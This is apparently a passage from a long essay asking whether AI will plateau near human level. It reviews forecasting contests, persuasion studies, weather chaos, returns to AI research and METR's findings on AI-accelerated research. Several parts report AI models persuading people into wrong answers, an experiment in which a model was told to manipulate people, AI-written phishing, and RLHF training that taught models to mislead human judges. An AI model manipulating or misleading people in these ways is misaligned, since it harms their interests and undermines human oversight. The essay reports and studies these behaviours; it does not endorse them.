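Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for such a limit in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They prefer to talk about people's power over their environment rather than their intelligence, and that power has come mainly from tools and knowledge. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet are "superintelligent" compared with them. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people using it.

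They also think games give a misleading idea of what machines can do. Chess rewards fast calculation and humans are slow, so a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They argue that few real tasks are like this, and that when one does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people stay in charge of the rest. They expect AI to far exceed human performance on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. On many others, they believe irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit it sets.

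They therefore predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted it was unclear how much allowance to make for small human failings, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or a lack of patience.

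The comparison with people who use AI is a weak part of the argument. A person who can copy the machine's answer never has to do worse than the machine, however able it becomes, so the comparison can't reveal a limit on the machine. Speed also explains machines' success at chess less well than they suggest. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers trained a network that played fast online games at grandmaster level without looking ahead, although it had learned from the judgements of a program that did. And mathematicians had more than 160 years to think about the Riemann hypothesis before AI helped to prove it. The two predictions are better than the general argument because they name specific tasks and results can contradict them.

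### Forecasting against superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and waiting to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance. He later found a small group of people who were consistently good at forecasting, and called them superforecasters.

His Forecasting Research Institute now runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. Comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning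 that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would occur by chance 41 per cent of the time.

The benchmark reports an index equal to 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Constant answers of 50 per cent score 50, and a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special preparation just over 61. All four scores are closer to 50 than to 100. High irreducible error would produce this result, but so would unskilled forecasting.

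Good Judgment, a company that sells the superforecasters' services, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from one round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, though research shows that teams do better. The AI systems have since answered different questions, and some questions are much easier than others. As Harford notes, it is easier to say whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month than whether Vladimir Putin will still be president of Russia in 2030. The institute adjusts for difficulty but says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

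Superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the result. In a survey published in February 2026, their median guess was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several who thought beating it would prove little, because many questions concern sports, weather and financial data, and because one of many systems would eventually beat it by luck.

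### Forecasting against market prices

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, mostly markets where people bet on events. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens sells for 70 cents, the price implies a 70 per cent chance of that event. Most of the forecasters saw such a price before answering, so a system could do well by copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

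*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), tested whether any forecaster had added information to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, none did reliably better, not even the superforecasters. The test was hard because it compared forecasters with a price ten days newer than the one they had seen.

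Two entries came close, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Dominus thinks it fair to judge each one alone because other people had already singled them out. By that standard both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Submitting the market price they were shown would have scored about 70.9 on the index for market questions, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. But the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 questions, so neither result is secure.

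There is direct evidence that the market price is not the best possible forecast, and so not a ceiling. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and tests it on 1,610 questions from 322 busy markets. The market's Brier score was 0.111 and the system's was worse, at 0.126. But a mixture with about two thirds of the weight on the market and one third on the AI scored 0.106, better than either alone. The AI could improve on the price only if its forecasts contained information that the price had missed.

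The same work suggests that superforecasters hadn't reached the lowest possible error either. Language models tend to hedge, giving 60 per cent to events they have reason to think are 85 per cent likely, so Alur and colleagues use a fixed formula to push every forecast away from 50 per cent. It turns 60 per cent into 67 and 80 per cent into 92. A similar adjustment also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for small human failings, including poor calibration, but a forecast that a simple formula can improve still contains some reducible error.

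Profits would be more dramatic evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of one forecasting company told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. This story is weak evidence, because founders who lose money are less likely to talk about it.

Tests on past events can give away the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. A model that knows the questioner has the answer can therefore deduce that it is no. Search results can also reflect later events. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which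 became famous only with the pandemic. Alur and colleagues checked for leaks of this kind and found that they hardly affected the scores, but questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid the problem.

### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. Both sides answer the same questions at about the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another.

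On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1 means about 1 per cent less.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
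|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For a year the bots made no visible progress against the professionals, and then most of the gap disappeared between two contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935, which means that equally good teams would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 94% of the time. This doesn't show that the teams are equally good, because the contests measure the gap imprecisely. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way.

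Individually, the best humans were still ahead. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. The bots are therefore near the top of the human range at this task, but not past it. In the spring, they did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on questions that asked for a number, though there were few multiple-choice or numerical questions.

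These contests contradict Good Judgment's suggestion that bots appear to match humans only because the human baseline is old. They are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the bots have caught up with trained humans but haven't meaningfully outperformed them.

### A ceiling or a passing moment

A machine that is improving will be level with the best humans at some point, whether or not it later passes them. The bots' score should stay near zero if the professionals are already close to the floor set by irreducible error, and turn positive if they aren't. The 2026 results are consistent with either possibility. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports another case of parity that is ambiguous in the same way, in which the Czech central bank's model missed quarterly growth by 0.22 percentage points on average and its economists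 by 0.21.

Later contests could slowly settle the matter. With the margin of error Metaculus had in the spring, it would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen contests of that size, to show that bots were one point better than professionals. One contest would be enough to show a five-point lead. A large advantage for machines should therefore be obvious within a year or two. If the gap stayed near zero over many contests while the models kept improving at other things, that would be good evidence for a ceiling.

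A quicker test is to look at how often the two sides disagree. For any given information there is only one best probability, so forecasters who are both at the floor must give nearly the same answers. If one forecaster says p and another says q, the Brier score of their average is

(the mean of their two scores) − (p − q)² / 4

Two forecasters with equal scores who typically differ by 20 percentage points could each improve by 0.01 by averaging their forecasts, so neither has reached the limit of what can be predicted. Bridgewater's combination of AI forecasts and market prices worked for the same reason. If bots and professionals agreed on almost everything, that would support the claim that they are near the limit, unless they were copying the same source.

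de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, expects the machines to keep improving because their present faults look fixable. They can't open some web pages, for example, and they sometimes misapply probability. A year earlier he had thought that they couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks that much of what forecasters call judgement is a substitute for analysis they have no time to do. His company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files to answer one question. Information that is public but tedious to collect is exactly what could lower the floor.

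AI still seems weaker at some kinds of forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on these questions about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

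Forecasts of AI progress show clearly that trained humans can be some way above the lowest error possible in an unpredictable world. Forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated this progress year after year. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year. A single surprise could be bad luck, but forecasters could correct for errors that keep falling on the same side, so those errors are not irreducible.

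I think the forecasters are close to the lowest possible error on many ordinary questions but have not reached it, so machines will probably surpass them by a modest margin. Even a modest margin would be profitable in a prediction market. If a contract costs 60 cents and the true chance is 65 per cent, each purchase earns about 8 per cent on average. A ceiling on forecasting scores would also not cap an agent's ability to prepare for several outcomes, react quickly to whichever occurs, or make the future more predictable by controlling it.

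### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is harder to test, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for its tests of persuasion. Some tests asked people only whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, which required no sacrifice. Another asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

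Most of the large experiments since then have the same limitation. In the largest, which *Science* published in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but the participants gave up nothing by changing their minds. Training a model to persuade made more difference than making it larger or telling it about the person, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

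In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for political advertisements. Professionals make those advertisements, so this is some evidence of a machine doing better than trained persuaders. But a conversation has an advantage over a short advertisement, and the study measured what people said about the candidates, not whether they would make a sacrifice.

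Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to the prediction in 2025. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz, while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and people it misled earned less. However, the loss was small, the people misled didn't know they were acting against their interests, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not professional negotiators or confidence tricksters.

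In the one direct comparison with human experts, AI appears to have done about as well as they did. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails with harmless links to 101 volunteers. Personalised emails written entirely by AI got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same as those written by human experts, while generic emails got 12 per cent.

Google DeepMind ran what was probably the largest experiment of 2026 to address manipulation directly, with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. A model told to manipulate people could change their beliefs and behaviour, in settings that included simulated investments. The experiment tested whether a model can manipulate people at all, so we can't tell from it whether a skilled human would have done better.

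Machines are already more persuasive than ordinary people, which is consistent with the prediction, but nobody has properly tested them against experts when the stakes are high. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve an experiment in which people could lose their savings. Human fraudsters persuade some victims to hand over their savings, so a machine that was only as persuasive as they are could do great harm, especially if it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

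### Weather

Irreducible error is easier to study in the atmosphere, where physics explains the source of the uncertainty. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran a simple computer model of the weather, typing 0.506 where the first run had used 0.506127, and the two runs soon looked completely different. Lorenz had found chaos, in which small differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the result.

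If a small error doubles every d days, an initial error e grows to a size E, too large for a useful forecast, after

T = d × log₂(E / e)

If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends useful forecasts by two days, and cutting it to a tenth extends them by between six and seven. By this formula, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked if their measurements were good enough, though each extra day would be harder to gain.

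Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in measurement therefore gains less time than the one before. Suppose forecasts are useful for ten days, halving the error adds two days, and each further halving adds half as much as the last. Even perfect measurements of everything but the tiniest eddies would add only four days in all. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues calculated that cutting the initial errors to a tenth would add up to five days to forecasts of ordinary weather in the middle latitudes, and that such forecasts have a limit of around two weeks.

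AI weather models have made forecasts more accurate with far less computing, but without clearly extending this horizon. Traditional models calculate the physics of the atmosphere step by step on a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from about four decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next, and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. It was more accurate than the leading European physical model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its successor, GenCast (2024), produces many possible forecasts for the next 15 days to show how uncertain they are, and was more accurate than the European equivalent on 97 per cent of measures. Much of the error in the older forecasts was therefore reducible, even after meteorologists had spent decades improving them.

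One result casts doubt on the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched what later happened. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. Nobody can make real forecasts this way, because the adjustment uses the weather that the model is supposed to predict. Some of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's faults, since the same starting conditions helped another AI model much less. Selz and Craig (2023) found that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

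If the two-week limit on weather forecasts holds, it will apply to a superintelligence as much as to a national weather service, unless the superintelligence can measure the atmosphere far more finely or control it. But this limit, which is set by chaos, is far beyond what an unaided human can do. A person with no instruments can only look at the sky and guess a day or two ahead, and people came close to the limit only by building machines.

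## Limits set by diminishing returns to research

AI improves largely because people do research on it, and research tends to get harder as a field matures. The easy improvements come first, and later ones take more people, time and experiments. If further improvements required too much research just as machines approached the best humans, AI could stay near human level for decades, even with no barrier in physics or mathematics. I. J. Good expected the opposite, because machines that matched human engineers could do the research themselves. The outcome depends on whether machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

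### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The singularity hypothesis is the idea that AI will improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds any human's. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good evidence for the growth that is supposed to follow.

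He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish in the shallows are caught first, and the ones left are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

Computer chips are his main example. Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity every two years only because the industry put about eighteen times as much effort into research. This undermines one of Nick Bostrom's arguments for an explosion. Harris explains in *Summary* that Bostrom thought roughly constant effort had kept computers doubling, so cleverer designers would make them double faster and faster.

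David Chalmers, another philosopher, had argued that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat cleverer than most people but could design a computer when they couldn't. Thorstad replies that one example can't show that the proportion holds at every level, as an intelligence explosion would require. Besides, some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than he was but didn't design the first computer.

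Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than hardware improves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

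These arguments are stronger against a sudden explosion than against steady progress past human level. A tenfold speed-up is still large. Whether progress is linear also depends on the unit, since each equal gain in Elo rating multiplies a chess program's odds of winning by the same factor. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He regards that as too slow for an explosion, but it would take machines far beyond the human range.

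New methods can also make new improvements possible, as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems did by giving AI developers a set of fairly easy ones. Thorstad anticipates the reply that machines might be better at finding improvements, and answers that the easy ones run out no matter who finds them. That is true, but the number of improvements found also depends on how many researchers are looking. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort eighteen-fold, partly because it had to train people, whereas a company with enough chips can copy a machine researcher in minutes.

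### A model of research that gets harder

Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways of measuring how fast ideas get harder to find. Google DeepMind restated the model in its 2025 safety plan as

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β) I^λ

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and the left side is its growth rate. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate from the same research input falls by a factor of 2^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower.

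The returns to research, r = λ/β, are roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research input grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r for chips was about 5. Thorstad is right that ideas about chips were getting harder to find, but capacity still grew much faster than research input.

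Suppose a fixed number of people do all the research on AI software. Let λ be 1 and β be 1.2, which makes r about 0.83, and let the first doubling of efficiency take a year. Each doubling then takes 2.3 times as long as the one before. Five doublings take 49 years and ten take about 3,200 years, so progress practically stalls.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the model gives

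(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β) (cA)^λ = θc^λ A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β equals β(r − 1), so it is positive when r is greater than 1, and growth then speeds up as A rises. Growth slows if r is less than 1 and stays at the same rate if r equals 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table compares the cases, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling time of one year.

| Who does the research | r | Fifth doubling takes | First five doublings take | First ten doublings take |
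|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of people | 0.83 | 28 years | 49 years | 3,200 years |
| AI | 0.83 | 1.7 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| AI | 1 | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| AI | 1.25 | 0.6 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |

With r at 1.25, the doublings come so fast that efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. That can't happen, so growth must depart from the model before then. As a warning about such curves, Thorstad cites a famous model from 1960 that fitted the growth of the world's population well but implied that the population would be infinite by 2026.

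With r at 0.83, progress slows but never reaches a ceiling, and efficiency still grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. Diminishing returns produce a near stall only in the first row, where research input has stopped growing and machines contribute nothing. This makes it hard to explain a human ceiling by diminishing returns. If machines become about as good as people at most things, they can probably do AI research too, and their contribution should end the stall at about the level where the argument says progress stops.

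### Estimates of the returns

The best data come from computer chess, where the program Stockfish has a long public record of changes and their effects. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. The break-even value of 1 is a little more than one standard error higher, so the estimate suggests slowing growth without ruling out acceleration.

Their estimates for other kinds of software are much less certain. The 90 per cent intervals run from 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, from 0.46 to 3.67 for the amount of experience that reinforcement learning needs, and from 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a method of planning under constraints. Only the interval for programs that solve problems like 3-SAT, from 1.28 to 6.90, lies entirely above 1. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because programmers may put in more work when a project is going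 well. None of these estimates is for large language models.

The model's most important omission is the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

This formula comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI supplies all the labour but the supply of chips is fixed, growth accelerates only if 0.55r > 1, rather than r > 1, so r has to be above about 1.8. With r at 1.25, growth would slow, and each doubling would take 1.19 times as long as the last. More chips would help, but their supply depends on factories and electricity, which grow more slowly than software can improve.

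The model also represents progress as running more copies of the same researcher. A better AI may have ideas that no number of copies of its predecessor would have had, which would make the true returns higher. Efficiency also has a maximum, because every task needs some computation, but nobody knows how far away that maximum is.

### Anthropic's research speed

METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. The main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's index of ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

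*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis put the figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

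Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the researchers themselves were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Ability grows through both training compute and better software, and only software has sped up, so software progress is perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine. Ideas have meanwhile become harder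 to find, which raises her guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used data on how much code Anthropic's staff produce and also concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, on the assumption that the quality of the code hadn't fallen.

Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute his argument, because experiments use separate compute.

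nostalgebraist makes a more thorough objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's report appeared. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's began to do so in late 2025. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI should have sped up again, but its public models show no sign of this. Anthropic may instead have benefited later from the same technique. Epoch AI also dates the industry's acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

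This explanation fits the public data well, and METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. But METR attributed most of the present speed-up to AI, based partly on unreleased models and private data. Both explanations count against a ceiling based on diminishing returns, because either machines are adding to the research effort or human researchers found a new technique that made progress easier.

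### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measurement, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

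If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a fall of 0.156 means the probability the model typically assigns to what actually comes next rises by about 17 per cent. The earlier rate corresponds to about 2 per cent a year. Under the standard scaling laws, each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so a faster fall is the opposite of what diminishing returns would predict.

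A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that several delayed improvements arrived together. OpenAI had trouble enlarging its training runs for two years, and its president said the model of about March 2026 brought together two years of research. Nine months at the new rate bring as much progress as five years at the old one, so a two-year backlog seems too small to explain the change by itself. But the old rate was low partly because of those two bad years, and gw also expects some of the gain to come from larger training runs that OpenAI could by then afford. The next few models should help to settle this, because gains from a backlog would run out. Whatever the cause, pretraining loss doesn't measure any gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out.

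### What a doubled pace implies

AI could double the pace of progress even if it is bad at some parts of research. A model might, for example, choose experiments well but be unable to invent new methods. Suppose that AI does 80 per cent of a researcher's work ten times as fast and gives no help with the remaining 20 per cent, which includes inventing methods. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, so the researcher is 3.6 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that is enough to double the pace of software progress with no extra compute.

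This kind of speed-up has a limit. If AI did its 80 per cent instantly, the researcher would be five times as productive and progress would be 2.4 times as fast. Progress could be faster still only if machines did some of the remaining work or the company bought more compute. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour would mean that AI already helps with more than 90 per cent of the work, so little of it would still depend on people.

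The 2026 measurements don't conflict with the chess estimate of 0.83 for r. In the model, progress speeds up whenever research input starts to grow faster, whatever the value of r. Anthropic's input has grown faster because machines have joined its human researchers. The value of r matters later, when machines do nearly all the work and the only way to get more research out of the same chips is to improve the software.

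Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's evidence makes the first stage look much stronger than he had believed, and the third a little stronger. For the second stage, a doubling of speed contradicts the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour almost useless. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, a possibility he had always found more plausible than that view.

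### Forecasts of the step past human level

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. According to Thorstad, the median answer was an even chance of human-level machine intelligence within 40 years, and a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of it. More than half thought a weakened version of the argument for an intelligence explosion had a more than 40 per cent chance of being correct. Early results from a 2022 survey were similar. The researchers therefore took an explosion seriously, but most thought superintelligence was unlikely to follow human-level machine intelligence within two years.

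*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, has AI go from fully automated programming to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same step would take from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, before allowing for any help from AI.

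In November, after METR's report changed their minds, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On these forecasts, AI could go from replacing the best researchers to surpassing nearly every kind of expert in less than a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions from the same weeks, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

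These forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate that AI is causing most of Anthropic's acceleration. If Tadepalli or nostalgebraist is right about the cause, much of the reason for the change disappears. The forecasts also depend on the speed-up continuing to grow, and one measurement of a doubled pace can't show that it will.

Others writing in the same month were more doubtful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, but did not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Davidson, writing two days after the AI Futures Project, thought an explosion had become more likely but still "could go either way". He expected full automation of the research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated after that.

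## Why non-experts struggle to tell how a system compares with experts

Forecasts about machines passing human level depend partly on how good the machines are now, and most people judge that from their own use of a chatbot. This works for things they can do themselves, as when a cook notices that a recipe has ten times too much salt. On other subjects, they have to go by how fluent, confident and neat an answer seems. In a person, these are fair signs of competence, because someone who can write fluently about contract law has usually spent years studying it. A language model can write fluently about almost anything, so its fluency is poor evidence that it has the law right.

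Often only an expert would notice the errors that separate a competent answer from an expert one. If an AI drafts a will, the user can check that the house goes to the right daughter, but he may not know that in English law she will usually lose the house if she signs the will as a witness.

### A beginner's view of chess

Suppose a beginner with an Elo rating of 800 plays ten games against a club player rated 1600 and ten against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. By the Elo formula, the beginner should score about one point in 100 games against the club player and one in 160,000 against Carlsen. Ignoring draws, he has a 90 per cent chance of losing all ten games to the club player, and he is practically certain to lose all ten to Carlsen. If he loses all twenty, he knows that both are better than he is, but he can't tell from his results which of them is stronger. He would need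 to play the club player about 300 times to have a 95 per cent chance of winning at least once.

If Carlsen played the club player, a single game would nearly always show who is better, because Carlsen would be about a 1,600-to-one favorite. The beginner could referee, since he knows what checkmate is.

A beginner at chess at least knows when he has lost, but someone who asks two AI models about a rash gets two plausible answers and may never find out that one was wrong.

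### Experiments with lay and expert judges

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions released in 2023, gives some idea of how large the gap between experts and non-experts can be. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't be enough to answer them. Experts in the relevant field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent not counting clear mistakes they spotted afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question.

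A non-expert could try to compare two AI models by answering such questions himself and counting how often each model agreed with him. Suppose one model is right 65 per cent of the time and the other 95 per cent, and everyone's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. The first model would agree with him on 30 per cent of the questions and the second on 33 per cent. He would need about 1,300 questions for each model before that gap reached twice its standard error. A specialist who got 65 per cent right would agree with the models on 46 and 62 per cent of the questions, and would need only about 75 questions for each.

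Developers can make the problem worse by training a model on the approval of people who miss its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train on human preferences. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to test it. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were wrong, and the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

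| Task and source of the training score | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored on earlier judges' verdicts | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, scored on votes for chatbot answers | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, scored on two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

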